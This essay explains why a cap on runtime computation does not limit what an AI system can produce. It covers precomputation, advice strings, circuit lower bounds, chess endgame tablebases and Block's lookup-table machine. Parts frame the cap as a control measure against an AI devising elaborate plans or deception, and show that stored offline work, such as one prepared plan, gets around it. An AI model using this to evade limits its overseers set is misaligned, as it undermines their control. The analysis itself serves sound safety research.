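# Precomputation, Advice and Trained Knowledge: What a Limit on Runtime Computation Does Not Cover

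## What a limit on runtime steps promises

A runtime cap is a limit on the computation a system may use while it produces one answer or one decision. Computer scientists have studied such limits since the 1960s, mainly to sort problems by the time they need. For artificial intelligence a cap has a further attraction, because it looks like a limit on what a system can work out, and so on how elaborate a plan or a deception it could come up with. In its strongest form the promise is this:

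> An agent allowed T steps per decision cannot output anything that takes more than T steps to find.

A program is a fixed, finite list of instructions. A step is one elementary operation of the machine that runs the program, such as adding two numbers or reading one memory cell. How much work fits into a step depends on the machine, so "T steps" has a definite meaning only for a particular machine. Complexity theorists usually work with the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. With a larger alphabet, one new symbol can stand for several old ones. For any constant c, this can cut a running time of f(n) steps on inputs of length n to f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps.

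The usual unit of computation for neural networks is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, and legal compute thresholds use it too. A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed when the model answers. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, which in a language model yields one token, a word or piece of a word. Training compute is the computation used to set the weights, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. Since each token takes a roughly known number of FLOP, a cap on inference compute in practice limits how many tokens a given model may produce.

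### The theorem behind the promise

The mathematical support comes from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 and Stearns and F. C. Hennie sharpened a year later. For any ordinary time bound f(n), there is a yes-or-no problem that some program solves within about f(n) log f(n) steps but that no program solves in a time that grows more slowly than f(n). For instance, some problems can be solved in quadratic time but not in linear time.

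The proof constructs a hard problem whose input is the text of a program. The task is to run that program on its own text for f(n) steps, where n is the length of the text, and return the opposite of its answer. Suppose someone proposes a much faster program, F, for this task. When F is given its own text, padded with blanks if necessary to make the input long enough, it finishes within the f(n) steps. The correct answer is then the opposite of F's, so F is wrong on that input. The logarithmic factor allows for the time spent simulating the program and counting its steps.

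F fails on one input, and its owner can fix this by adding a line with the right answer for that input. But the repaired program is a new text, and the same argument produces a new input on which it fails. No finite number of repairs removes every failure, which is why the theorem holds for a fixed program that must handle inputs of every length.

If only finitely many questions can arise, someone can finish the repairs by writing every answer into the program. The program then needs only enough steps to read the question and go to the right entry. The theorem gives no lower bound on running time for a finite set of questions.

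Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, lists a general version of this point among the common criticisms of the field: statements about growth need not imply anything for the input sizes people care about, such as 10,000. Aaronson does not think this justifies dismissing the theory, since it is the best approximate theory available and anyone who rejects its conclusions should explain why. That seems right for most uses of complexity theory, but a runtime cap is an awkward case because the cap is a single finite number and a deployed system will only receive finitely many questions of limited length. Whether anyone could compute and store the answers in practice is a serious question, but the hierarchy theorem does not settle it.

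The problem is the word "find", as an example that Aaronson uses for another purpose shows. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1. A program that contains the exponent can print the prime's decimal digits in a number of steps polynomial in how many digits there are. Nobody had a comparably efficient method that provably outputs the *next* prime. Suppose that someone runs the slow search once and records the gap between the two primes. Primes of that size are about 30 million apart on average, so the gap would probably have eight digits or so. A program that also contains those digits can print the next prime about as fast as the old one. Whether that output takes more than T steps to find depends on whether the search counts, since it was done before the program ran.

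### Chess endgames, worked out in advance

Chess endgame tablebases are a large, exact example of the same thing. A tablebase covers every legal position with a given small number of pieces, kings included. For each position it records whether the side to move wins, loses or draws under perfect play, usually with some measure of the distance to the win. In 2018 Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the free Syzygy tables for all seven-piece positions. The tables hold 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or around 0.35 bits per position, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

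The generating program works backwards from checkmate. It first marks every position in which one side is checkmated as lost for that side. It then marks a position as won for the player to move if some legal move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program repeats these two rules, moving one turn further from checkmate each time, until a pass marks no new positions. The remaining unmarked positions are draws.

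The table for king and queen against king is small. Symmetry leaves 10 squares for the lone king, then at most 60 for the other king and 62 for the queen, which makes 37,200 arrangements before the program discards the illegal ones. Bigger tables depend on smaller ones. A capture in a seven-piece position leads to a six-piece position, so the program must build the six-piece tables first. A pawn that promotes turns into another piece, so among tables of the same size, the program must build those with fewer pawns first.

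Guo spent five months on the seven-piece set, using two machines, one of them with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of working memory. If the larger machine ran without a break at a few billion clock cycles per second, its threads went through roughly 10^19 cycles in total, or some tens of thousands for each position in the table.

Playing from the finished table takes very little computation. The program lists the legal moves, looks up the value of the position after each one, and picks a move with the best value. *Strongly solved Ostle*, a paper on a recent board game, defines a game as strongly solved when the value of every legal position is known. A winning strategy then follows from this kind of comparison.

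An individual lookup is hardly more complicated. Lichess' *Op1*, which announces a partial eight-piece table of 63 tebibytes, describes the steps. The server guesses which side is winning, computes the position's index number, runs a binary search in a file header to locate the compressed block, reads the block from memory or disk, and decompresses it as far as the value it needs. A wrong guess requires a second lookup with the colours swapped, and a draw always requires both lookups.

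The lookup takes the same few operations however far away the win is, even in one seven-piece position where Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (single turns by one side) before White makes a winning capture.

Without a table, the best known way to be sure of the answer is to do the backward analysis on the spot, at least for the pieces on the board and whatever they can turn into. That repeats a good part of the work that went into the tables, whereas a program that has the tables needs only a handful of lookups. The gap is enormous, but much smaller than counting lines of play would suggest. *Chess AI* gives the usual measure of the difficulty, the Shannon number of 10^120, as a lower bound on the number of possible games. Looking ahead through all continuations for 1,034 half-moves would mean more than 10^311 lines even if each side had only two moves to choose from at every turn.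 No sensible programmer would search that way, because the same positions recur along countless lines and there are only about 4 × 10^14 seven-piece positions in all.

In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one drawing move on move 66, a bishop retreat to the corner. Establishing this convincingly without a precomputed table took about thirty years. FinalGen, the first program that could resolve the position, dates from 2012. It has to generate each ending afresh and handles only endings in which each side has exactly one piece besides its king and pawns. A lookup in the partial eight-piece endgame table now confirms the move.

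Ordinary chess engines, which search ahead from the current position within a time limit, find strong moves in arbitrary positions but with no absolute guarantee of quality. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts them with tablebases, which play perfectly, "effortlessly, via table lookup", but only where they apply. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) checked two leading engines, with Stockfish set to limited strength, against tablebases for up to five pieces. When allowed to search up to 400 positions in four-piece endings, both engines made far fewer mistakes than their neural networks did without search, but they still made some. Under a tight enough limit on steps, then, a program that looks up its moves in a table plays better than one that searches, in the positions the table covers.

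The table has its own limit, which is its size. Eight-piece chess has about 3.8 × 10^16 positions, nearly a hundred times as many as seven-piece chess. In the 2026 forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, de Man, who wrote the Syzygy generator and posts as syzygy, estimated that the complete set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes. After some trial runs, de Man thought that even the largest tables without pawns might take about twelve and a half days each to generate on a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory. De Man wrote that generation was "looking quite doable" and thought the real problem was finding someone willing to host the result.

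### The two-phase picture

The work in the chess case has two phases. In the offline phase, before anyone knows the question, a procedure runs for P steps and produces a store of size S. In the online phase, a second procedure receives a question, consults the store and answers in T steps. Building the store and using it to answer Q questions takes P + QT steps in total. For the seven-piece tables, P is around 10^19 cycles, S is 18.4 terabytes, T is a few lookups per legal move, and Q depends on how much people and engines use the tables.

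Theorists formalize the same division. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) models an attacker as a pair of algorithms. The offline algorithm has direct access to the problem's fixed data and outputs a string, which cryptographers call advice. The online algorithm gets that string as an extra input.

Which of the four quantities theorists bound depends on their purpose. *Constant Time with Minimal Preprocessing, a Robust and Extensive Complexity Class* (2025) keeps them all small. For a size parameter N, the offline phase may take time proportional to N, and the online phase may take only a constant number of steps. Even this is enough to compute products, quotients, logarithms and roots of whole numbers far larger than N. *Data Structures Meet Cryptography* (2019) bounds the length of the advice and the online time, but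 places no limit on P, the computation used to produce the advice.

Cryptographers assume the attacker can prepare in advance because real attackers do. *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation* gives the example of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key in public. Its security depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute in a suitable mathematical group. Attackers did a long computation for one fixed group and could then compute individual logarithms in it quickly. Such an attack is worthwhile when many users share the group, that is, when Q is large.

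A runtime cap bounds T but not P, S or Q, which is why the promise fails. Aaronson quotes a principle of the physicist David Deutsch: "Knowledge requires a causal process to bring it into existence." The steps needed to find an answer must happen somewhere, but the principle allows them to happen before the question arrives. The cap guarantees only that the agent does at most T steps of new work on the question after it arrives, which is weaker than the promise.

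### Stored facts and stored computation

A store can hold facts about the world, such as a telephone number or the date of a treaty, which someone has to observe or be told because computation can't supply them. It can also hold results of computation, which anyone with the rules and enough time could recover. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives an everyday example of stored computation. A person who knows the single-digit products by heart uses a small lookup table to speed up a longer multiplication. If she had memorised all products of two- and three-digit numbers, nearly a million of them, she could multiply any of those numbers by recall alone.

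Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, captures the difference precisely in extreme cases. A short program containing the rules of chess can output all 18.4 terabytes of the seven-piece tables, so their complexity is tiny. A random password's complexity is close to its own length, because there is no shorter way to write it down.

Yet this measure does not capture why the chess tables are useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm. Both are easy to describe, so by the classical measures of information its weights contain almost none, even though they support superhuman play. The paper concludes that computation can create information for an observer with limited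 computing power. As a contrasting example, it gives configuration files full of randomly generated access keys, which contain plenty of information in the classical sense but almost no structure to learn.

Stored information undermines the promise of a runtime limit only when it contains the results of earlier computation. An agent that plays a perfect seven-piece chess endgame by looking up a few stored results has got around its cap, whereas an agent that recites a telephone number has not, because no amount of calculation alone would have produced the number. Most real stores contain both kinds of information, and the weights of a language model certainly do.

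An inspector also can't always tell from the store alone whether an entry is the result of a calculation or a list of facts. A good pseudorandom generator quickly stretches a short secret seed into a long string. Finzi and colleagues note that no polynomial-time observer without the seed can distinguish such a string from true randomness, so an inspector who lacks the seed might as well treat it as a list of facts.

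## Advice strings and circuits that differ by input length

Complexity theory has had a standard model of stored work since about 1980, when Richard Karp and Richard Lipton studied programs that take advice. Such a program receives an input x and a second string, the advice, which may depend on the length of x but not on its contents. All 2^n inputs of n bits share the same advice string, a_n, much as all seven-piece chess positions share the same endgame tables.

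The class P/f(n) contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time program solves with at most f(n) bits of advice on inputs of length n. The P stands for polynomial time, not the number of offline steps. P/1 allows a single bit for each length, and P/poly allows any polynomial number of bits, such as n^3. The definition limits the size of the store, S, and the number of online steps, T, but not the offline work. It doesn't require that any procedure could produce the advice strings.

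Theorists call a program without advice uniform, because the same finite text handles inputs of every length. A program with advice is nonuniform, since the advice can change arbitrarily from one length to the next.

### Circuits as programs for one length

A Boolean circuit takes a fixed number of input bits and passes them through gates, each of which computes the AND, OR or NOT of the bits it receives. The circuit has no loops, and its size is the number of gates. Because a circuit with 100 inputs can't accept 101 bits, solving a problem for all input lengths requires a circuit family, with one circuit for each length. The circuits in a family don't have to be related to each other.

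P/poly is exactly the class of problems with polynomial-size circuit families. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Non-Uniform Computation* prove this in two short steps.

A one-tape Turing machine that runs for t steps and uses s squares of tape can be turned into a circuit by laying out its run as a grid. Each row shows the tape's contents at one moment, along with the head's position and the machine's internal state, and the next moment goes in the row below. The head moves at most one square per step, so the content of a square depends only on that square and its two neighbours in the row above, and a fixed number of gates can compute it. The whole grid takes a constant times s × t gates, and the advice goes into the first row as constants. If the running time and the length of the advice are polynomial in n, so is the size of the circuit.

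In the other direction, the advice string is a description of the circuit. The program reads the description, evaluates the gates in order, and returns the value of the last one. The description lists each gate's type and the numbers of its input wires, so s gates fit into roughly 2s log s bits. The same program works for every problem in P/poly because everything specific to the problem is in the advice.

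### What short advice can do

One bit per length is already enough to decide a problem that no program can decide. The example in *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation* is this language, a set of strings made up entirely of ones:

> UHALT = {1^n : n, written in binary, encodes a program M and an input w such that M eventually halts on w}

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every M and w, whether M halts on w. The problem remains undecidable when each question is written as a row of n ones, but then only one input of each length could have the answer yes, so the advice bit a_n can be the answer for that input. The program checks that its input consists of ones and then returns a_n.

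The example is typical. There are only countably many programs but uncountably many infinite sequences of advice bits, so most problems in P/1 cannot be solved by any program without advice.

Adleman's theorem is a less extreme case, in which advice replaces coin tosses. The class BPP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm that tosses coins can answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The theorem states that every problem in BPP is also in P/poly. Leonard Adleman proved it for one-sided error in 1978, and Charles Bennett and John Gill extended it to two-sided error.

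The proof runs the algorithm m times with fresh coin flips and takes the majority answer. With m = 18n runs, a standard bound shows that the majority is wrong with probability at most e^−n on any one input. There are 2^n inputs of length n, so the probability that a random sequence of flips gives a wrong majority on at least one of them is at most (2/e)^n, which is less than 1. At least one sequence of flips therefore gives the right answer on every input of length n, and that sequence becomes the advice.

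For n = 100 the bound is about 5 × 10^−14, so nearly every set of coin tosses works. Someone could toss the coins once and save the result, which would almost certainly be perfect advice, though nobody could check it on all 2^100 inputs. The definition of P/poly does not distinguish this case, where advice is easy to get, from UHALT, where getting it is impossible in general.

Theorists expect that BPP equals P, meaning that polynomial-time algorithms need neither the coins nor the advice. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI proved the corresponding statement for algorithms whose memory is only logarithmic in the length of the input. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that a version for the proof checker Lean followed within about a week. The result does not settle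 whether BPP equals P.

Longer advice can hold a complete table of answers. A yes-or-no function of n bits has 2^n values, so 2^n bits are enough for any such function, however hard it is to compute. For n = 20 that is 1,048,576 bits, or 128 KiB, less than a typical phone photo. For n = 100 it is about 1.3 × 10^30 bits, nearly nine quadrillion times the size of the seven-piece chess tables. Polynomial advice is far shorter. At n = 100, for example, n^3 bits is one million bits. Some methods compromise between a full table and none, such as Martin Hellman's tables for inverting functions, which store some of the results and recompute the rest.

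### Most functions need huge circuits

Claude Shannon showed in 1949, by a counting argument, that for most functions no circuit can do the job of the big table with far fewer parts.

Each of the 2^n inputs can have the answer yes or no, so there are 2^(2^n) functions, and it takes 2^n bits to specify one. In a circuit with s gates, each two-input gate has one of 16 types, which takes 4 bits to specify, and naming the two wires that feed it takes about 2 log s bits (with logarithms to base 2) once s is much larger than n. The gates can be listed in any order, so s! descriptions give the same circuit, which saves about log s − 1.4 bits per gate. That leaves about log s + 5.4 bits per gate, so circuits with s gates can compute at most about 2^(s(log s + 5.4)) different functions.

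For this to reach 2^(2^n), s has to be about 2^n/n. Nearly all functions of n bits therefore need at least about that many gates, which is roughly 50,000 for n = 20 and over 10^28 for n = 100. Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that about 2^n/n gates are enough for every function. This is smaller than the number of entries in the table by a factor of n, but each gate takes about n bits to describe, so a written description of the circuit is about as long as the table.

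To guarantee that a runtime cap puts a problem out of reach, we would need a lower bound on circuit size, which holds for every circuit no matter how much work went into designing it. The time hierarchy theorem is not enough because it applies to a fixed program, and stored answers can get round it. Shannon's argument shows that most functions need large circuits, but it doesn't identify one, and a typical function is a patternless list of answers that nobody would want to compute.

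### If NP had small circuits

Many of the problems people do want to solve are in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a yes answer has a proof that is quick to check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible group.

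If P equals NP, all NP problems have fast programs and therefore small circuits. But P could differ from NP while NP still lies in P/poly. No efficient program would then solve every NP problem at all input lengths, but for each length, an advice string of moderate size would make the NP problems of that length easy. This would be close to the worst case for anyone relying on a runtime cap.

Karp and Lipton's theorem is the main evidence that NP does not have polynomial-size circuits. It shows that if NP had them, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy classifies questions by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for all". NP questions have the form "is there a y that passes this quick test?" Second-level questions have the form "is there a y such that every z passes?" or "does every y have a z that passes?" Theorists believe that each extra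 alternation makes harder questions possible, which a collapse would contradict.

The proof rewrites the mirror-image question "Does every y have a z that passes?" so that it begins with "there is". For a given y, asking whether a suitable z exists is an NP question. By assumption, a small circuit answers such questions, and a slightly larger circuit can find z by fixing its bits one at a time. The original question is therefore equivalent to "Is there a small circuit such that, for every y, the z it outputs passes?" The quick test checks each z, so an incorrect circuit can't produce a false yes. This makes the two kinds of second-level question equally powerful, and all the higher levels collapse to the second in the same way.

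Nobody has proved that NP lacks polynomial-size circuits. Every problem in P has such circuits, so a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. That question was still open when Fortnow wrote about it on 3 December 2026. Fortnow points out that a proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible set of weights for a neural network, and does not expect to live to see one. Aaronson, writing a week earlier after a run of AI-generated proofs, predicts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof is not far off.

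One of those proofs does give a lower bound against circuit families, but the circuits are algebraic, meaning that their gates add and multiply numbers. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that algebraic circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. Anthropic's lower bound on the number of gates is exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), which is more than any polynomial but far below the roughly 2^n gates of the best known circuits, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The bound holds however much offline work goes into constructing the circuit.

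Real computers, however, can do more than add and multiply. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. The theorem does not imply that NP lacks polynomial-size Boolean circuits, or even the weaker statement that is the theorem's closest Boolean counterpart.

People had used the exponential time hypothesis to quantify the hardness of NP problems. It says that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis that same autumn, in October 2026, with an algorithm that takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps. The algorithm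 doesn't help with some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT produces too many variables. But estimates of what a cap on runtime computation rules out can no longer rely on the hypothesis.

### Size limits and step limits

Whether a stored table counts against a limit depends on which quantity is limited. A circuit that looks up entries in a table of 2^20 arbitrary bits must contain the table's information in some form. The simplest design is a tree of two-way switches, in which the first input bit selects one half of the table, the second selects half of that half, and so on through 20 layers. This takes 2^20 − 1 switches of a few gates each. A better design might need only about 50,000 gates, but most tables allow no fewer. All these gates count towards the circuit's size, although in any single lookup almost all of them handle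 other entries.

A random-access machine, the usual model of an ordinary computer, keeps the table in numbered memory cells and can go straight to any of them. It uses the 20 input bits as an address and reads one cell. The lookup takes one step, or about 20 if each address bit counts separately, and the other 1,048,575 cells add nothing to the running time.

A limit of 10,000 gates rules out most tables for 20-bit questions, but a limit of 10,000 random-access steps rules out none. The step limit would also rule out no tables for 100-bit questions if a large enough memory could be built.

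A Turing machine's head has to travel along the tape, so reaching the millionth bit of advice takes about a million steps. The University of Waterloo notes can therefore assume that a polynomial-time machine has polynomially long advice, because the machine could not reach anything beyond that. Limiting a Turing machine's time also limits how much advice it can use, and the match with circuit size depends on this. By contrast, a random-access machine with polynomial time and unlimited memory can decide every yes-or-no problem, using the table of all 2^n answers as its advice.

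A circuit can simulate a random-access machine, but in the simplest construction each read needs its own tree of switches over the whole store, so T reads from a store of S bits require around S × T gates.

The depth of a circuit, which is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, behaves more like a number of steps. The tree for the 20-bit table has only 20 layers of switches. Gates on the same layer can work simultaneously, so a limit on response time resembles a limit on depth, and a large table can easily meet it.

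A runtime cap on an ordinary computer limits the number of random-access steps, so a table in memory can be as large as the hardware allows. A size limit would apply to the table, but it would restrict stored facts as much as stored computation.

### Advice that someone has to compute

One bit of advice per input length is enough to decide UHALT, the unary version of the halting problem. No known physical process could supply that bit for every length, so a sceptic can reasonably question whether P/poly is relevant to the limits of actual machines.

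The complaint doesn't weaken a theorem that a problem has *no* small circuits, because such a theorem covers every store that anyone could build, along with impossible ones. As *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation* explains, this is one reason cryptographers aim for security against nonuniform attackers, because protection against an unrealistically strong attacker also protects against a realistic one. Some cryptographers prefer definitions that count only attacks someone could actually construct. The complaint does matter for a proof that small circuits exist, because their existence doesn't mean anyone can build them. Such a proof therefore can't show by itself that a capped system could get around its cap.

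For decidable problems, the advice is always computable. One way to compute it is to list all circuits of a given size and test each on all 2^n inputs, using a slow algorithm to check the answers. But with 20 inputs and 1,000 gates, there are around 2^15,000 circuits to try.

Marshall's *Separating quantum and classical computing* (2025) quotes a far better method, which Johannes Köbler and Osamu Watanabe derived from work by Nader Bshouty and colleagues. If a problem A has polynomial-size circuits, a randomized polynomial-time procedure that never gives a wrong answer can help generate the advice. The procedure needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions in a single step. This oracle answers NP questions in which the quick test may consult a solver for A.

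Marshall's chapter *On Bounded Advice Classes* goes on to make the origin of the advice part of the definition. Its motivating examples include codebreakers who prepare an attack in advance and training runs, in which an expensive computation produces weights for a model that is comparatively cheap to run. A problem belongs to the class P/poly^C, where C is some other complexity class, if two conditions hold:

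- A polynomial-time program with an oracle for C can write out the advice string a_n when it receives only the length n, in the form of n ones.
- A polynomial-time program without the oracle can then decide every input of length n with the help of a_n.

Marshall uses an oracle because a machine that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially long tape, and it would be unclear which polynomial-size piece of the tape was the advice. A polynomial-time program that queries an oracle ends up with a short string.

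The chapter's central theorem connects bounded advice with unary languages, which are sets, like UHALT, of strings consisting only of ones. P/poly^C contains exactly the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with an oracle for some unary language that is itself decidable in polynomial time with an oracle for C. To turn advice into a unary language, one lays all the advice strings end to end and includes the string of j ones whenever the j-th bit is 1. The program can then recover its advice by querying the oracle one bit at a time. In the other direction, a polynomial-time program can only query strings of polynomial length, and there is just one string of ones for each length. The answers to all its possible queries can therefore be collected before seeing the input and fit into a polynomially long advice string.

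Marshall proves, without any unproved assumption, that computable advice can help. The class P/poly^EXP contains problems that are not in P, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p.

The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, the same result that seemed to support a runtime cap. The theorem implies that some problem L can be solved in 2^(n^3) steps but not in 2^(n^2). We read each input of L as a binary number x and replace it with a string of x ones, so an n-bit input becomes a string of length N, where N is up to about 2^n. If a program without advice could solve this unary version in N^c steps for some constant c, we could use it to solve L in about 2^(cn) steps, which for large n is far below 2^(n^2). So the unary version is not in P. But an exponential-time machine can solve it, and if its answer for each length is stored as one bit, a fast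 program can look up the answer.

Exponential offline work is hardly more feasible in practice than solving the halting problem, but the argument also works with polynomial offline work. If a problem takes more than 2^(3n) steps and at most 2^(4n), no program without advice solves its unary version within N^2 steps at every length N. A program that does about N^4 steps of offline work can store the answer for a given N, so the online phase only has to read its N input symbols and return the stored bit. For N = 1,000, this takes on the order of 10^12 steps offline and 1,000 online. The class P is too coarse to show this gain. A polynomial-time program can repeat polynomial offline work when the question arrives, so P/poly^P is simply P. A program limited to a fixed number of steps, though, may not be able to repeat that work.

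Whether advice from a source weaker than EXP enlarges P depends on statements about larger classes. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Advice from PSPACE enlarges P if and only if 2^O(n) memory can solve some problem that 2^O(n) time cannot. Marshall states the equivalence for EXP and its memory counterpart EXPSPACE, which allow any polynomial in the exponent. For those classes, the argument supports only the claim that the advice helps if they differ, not the converse.

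Advice from NP helps if an NP oracle lets exponential-time programs solve more problems. Nobody has proved that it does, and a proof would show that P does not equal NP, because the oracle would add no power if they were equal. Advice prepared by a quantum computer helps a classical randomized program if quantum computers can solve problems in exponential time that classical randomized computers can't.

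Labelled examples can also store the results of earlier computation. Suppose a quantum computer computes the correct answers for a polynomial number of randomly chosen inputs, and a classical program must use only these examples to answer new inputs. Marshall shows that a deterministic polynomial-time program can solve any problem solvable this way if the quantum computer gives it randomized advice, which is a string drawn from a probability distribution rather than a fixed string.

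Bounded advice also has a computational upper bound, which ordinary advice lacks. A polynomial-time program with an oracle for C can generate the advice and use it after receiving the question, so it can solve every problem in P/poly^C without any stored work. With C = EXP, for example, the halting problem is again unsolvable, since everything in P/poly^EXP is already in EXP. Once the offline machine has a limit, stored advice cannot let the online program solve problems that the offline machine could not have solved itself, though it can help the program produce answers much faster.

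## A lookup table that answers every question

Philosophy's best-known example of stored work is a machine that Ned Block described in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The machine talks sensibly about anything by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far. It is the limiting case of precomputation because it does almost nothing after a question arrives.

Block's target was the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms for a fixed time, say an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

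### Block's machine and his argument

A person can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Some of these strings read as conversations in which the second speaker always says something sensible. Block imagines a large, clever and well-funded team listing all such conversations. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is over.

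A more compact version arranges the conversations as a tree. Each branch stands for something the judge might say, and the team stores one reply on it. The machine keeps its place in the tree and follows the branch that matches the judge's message, which takes hardly more work than reading the message.

*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes what such a table would have to contain. If the judge says his name is Pradeep and later asks the program to repeat it, the reply on that branch includes "Pradeep". The table needs a separate but otherwise identical set of branches for a judge who gives his name as Michio. It also has to store delays, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would get suspicious if both answers came equally fast. Each reply therefore comes with a list of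 times at which to print its characters, and the machine simply waits during the pauses that look like thinking.

Block's argument has three premises:

1. According to the view he attacks, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be.
2. The machine has this capacity for conversations of up to an hour.
3. The machine has no intelligence, in the sense of thought or reason.

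The capacity is therefore not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

The table covers everything the judge could have typed, so the second premise doesn't rely on luck. Block also considers the time limit fair, because no human could pass a five-hundred-year test and the team could in principle prepare a table for a test of any fixed length.

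Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and compares it to a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and relays each one's moves to the other. Jones's brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block also compares the machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because someone at the other end hears the questions. The people who wrote the machine's replies never hear the questions. They influence the conversation only through what they stored beforehand, so their work is the offline phase and the machine's lookup is the online phase.

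Block denies that, by this reasoning, every program's intelligence belongs to its programmers. A machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would, he argues, have its own intelligence. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, some member of the team had already thought of that exact pun.

### The size of the table

Block's own estimate starts from 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10^1,500 strings. If the tree stores one reply to each remark, only the judge's fifty sentences create new branches, so it has far fewer complete branches, about 10^750.

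McDermott lets the judge type messages of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words in any order. That allows about 3 × 10^367 different messages. Fifty exchanges produce more than 10^18,000 branches, nearly all of them gibberish.

We can also count only the messages a judge is likely to type. Suppose the judge types for half the hour at 40 words a minute, or 1,200 words. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, puts the information in English text at about five bits per word. That makes 6,000 bits, so the table needs an entry for each of roughly 2^6,000, or 10^1,800, likely sequences of messages.

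No physical store comes close to holding the full table. Shieber's most generous limit is 10^200 bits for the whole observable universe, with one bit in every cube about 10^−35 metres across. Quantum gravity suggests that a region's surface area limits the information in it, which lowers the figure to around 10^120. Aaronson uses a similar bound of 10^122 bits for any observable process. Even with one bit per entry, 10^122 bits would cover only about 405 bits of input from the judge, which is 81 words or two minutes of typing. Squaring the limit would raise that to four minutes.

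Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, repeats the calculation for speech at 200 words a minute. A table that filled the universe at one bit per smallest cube could cover 37 seconds of speech, and one that filled a universe ten times as old could cover about half a second more. Signals from distant parts of the store would take too long to arrive, so the speed of light lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius with a terabit in every cubic centimetre could cover less than six seconds.

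Block anticipated the complaint about size and replied that a claim about the concept of intelligence fails if a counterexample is logically possible, whether or not anyone could build it. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, which would let the tapes fit inside a head. Shieber answered that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides, but accepted that the machine is conceptually possible. Block's argument can therefore survive as a point about concepts, but a runtime cap applies to machines that someone can build.

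A machine could get through one conversation using a small table that happens to contain the judge's questions, so Shieber treats the test as a random sample of possible conversations. If a machine can handle at most half of them, the probability that it passes 75 or more out of 100 randomly chosen tests is below about 1 in 500, and for 750 or more out of 1,000 it is below 1 in 10^27. A machine that does this well can almost certainly handle more than half of all possible conversations, and half of 10^1,800 is still far too many to store.

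The calculation depends on the machine's builders not knowing what the judge will ask. Physical limits rule out storing an answer to every question, but builders can still store answers to the questions they expect. Shieber mentions the "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays with topics the program was prepared for. Similarly, a system that has to act on only one foreseen occasion can store a single elaborate plan instead of a giant table.

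### Where the thinking happened

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, responds to the thought experiment by asking where the table came from. Something had to work out which replies were sensible, and Yudkowsky argues that the thinking happened in the process that built the table.

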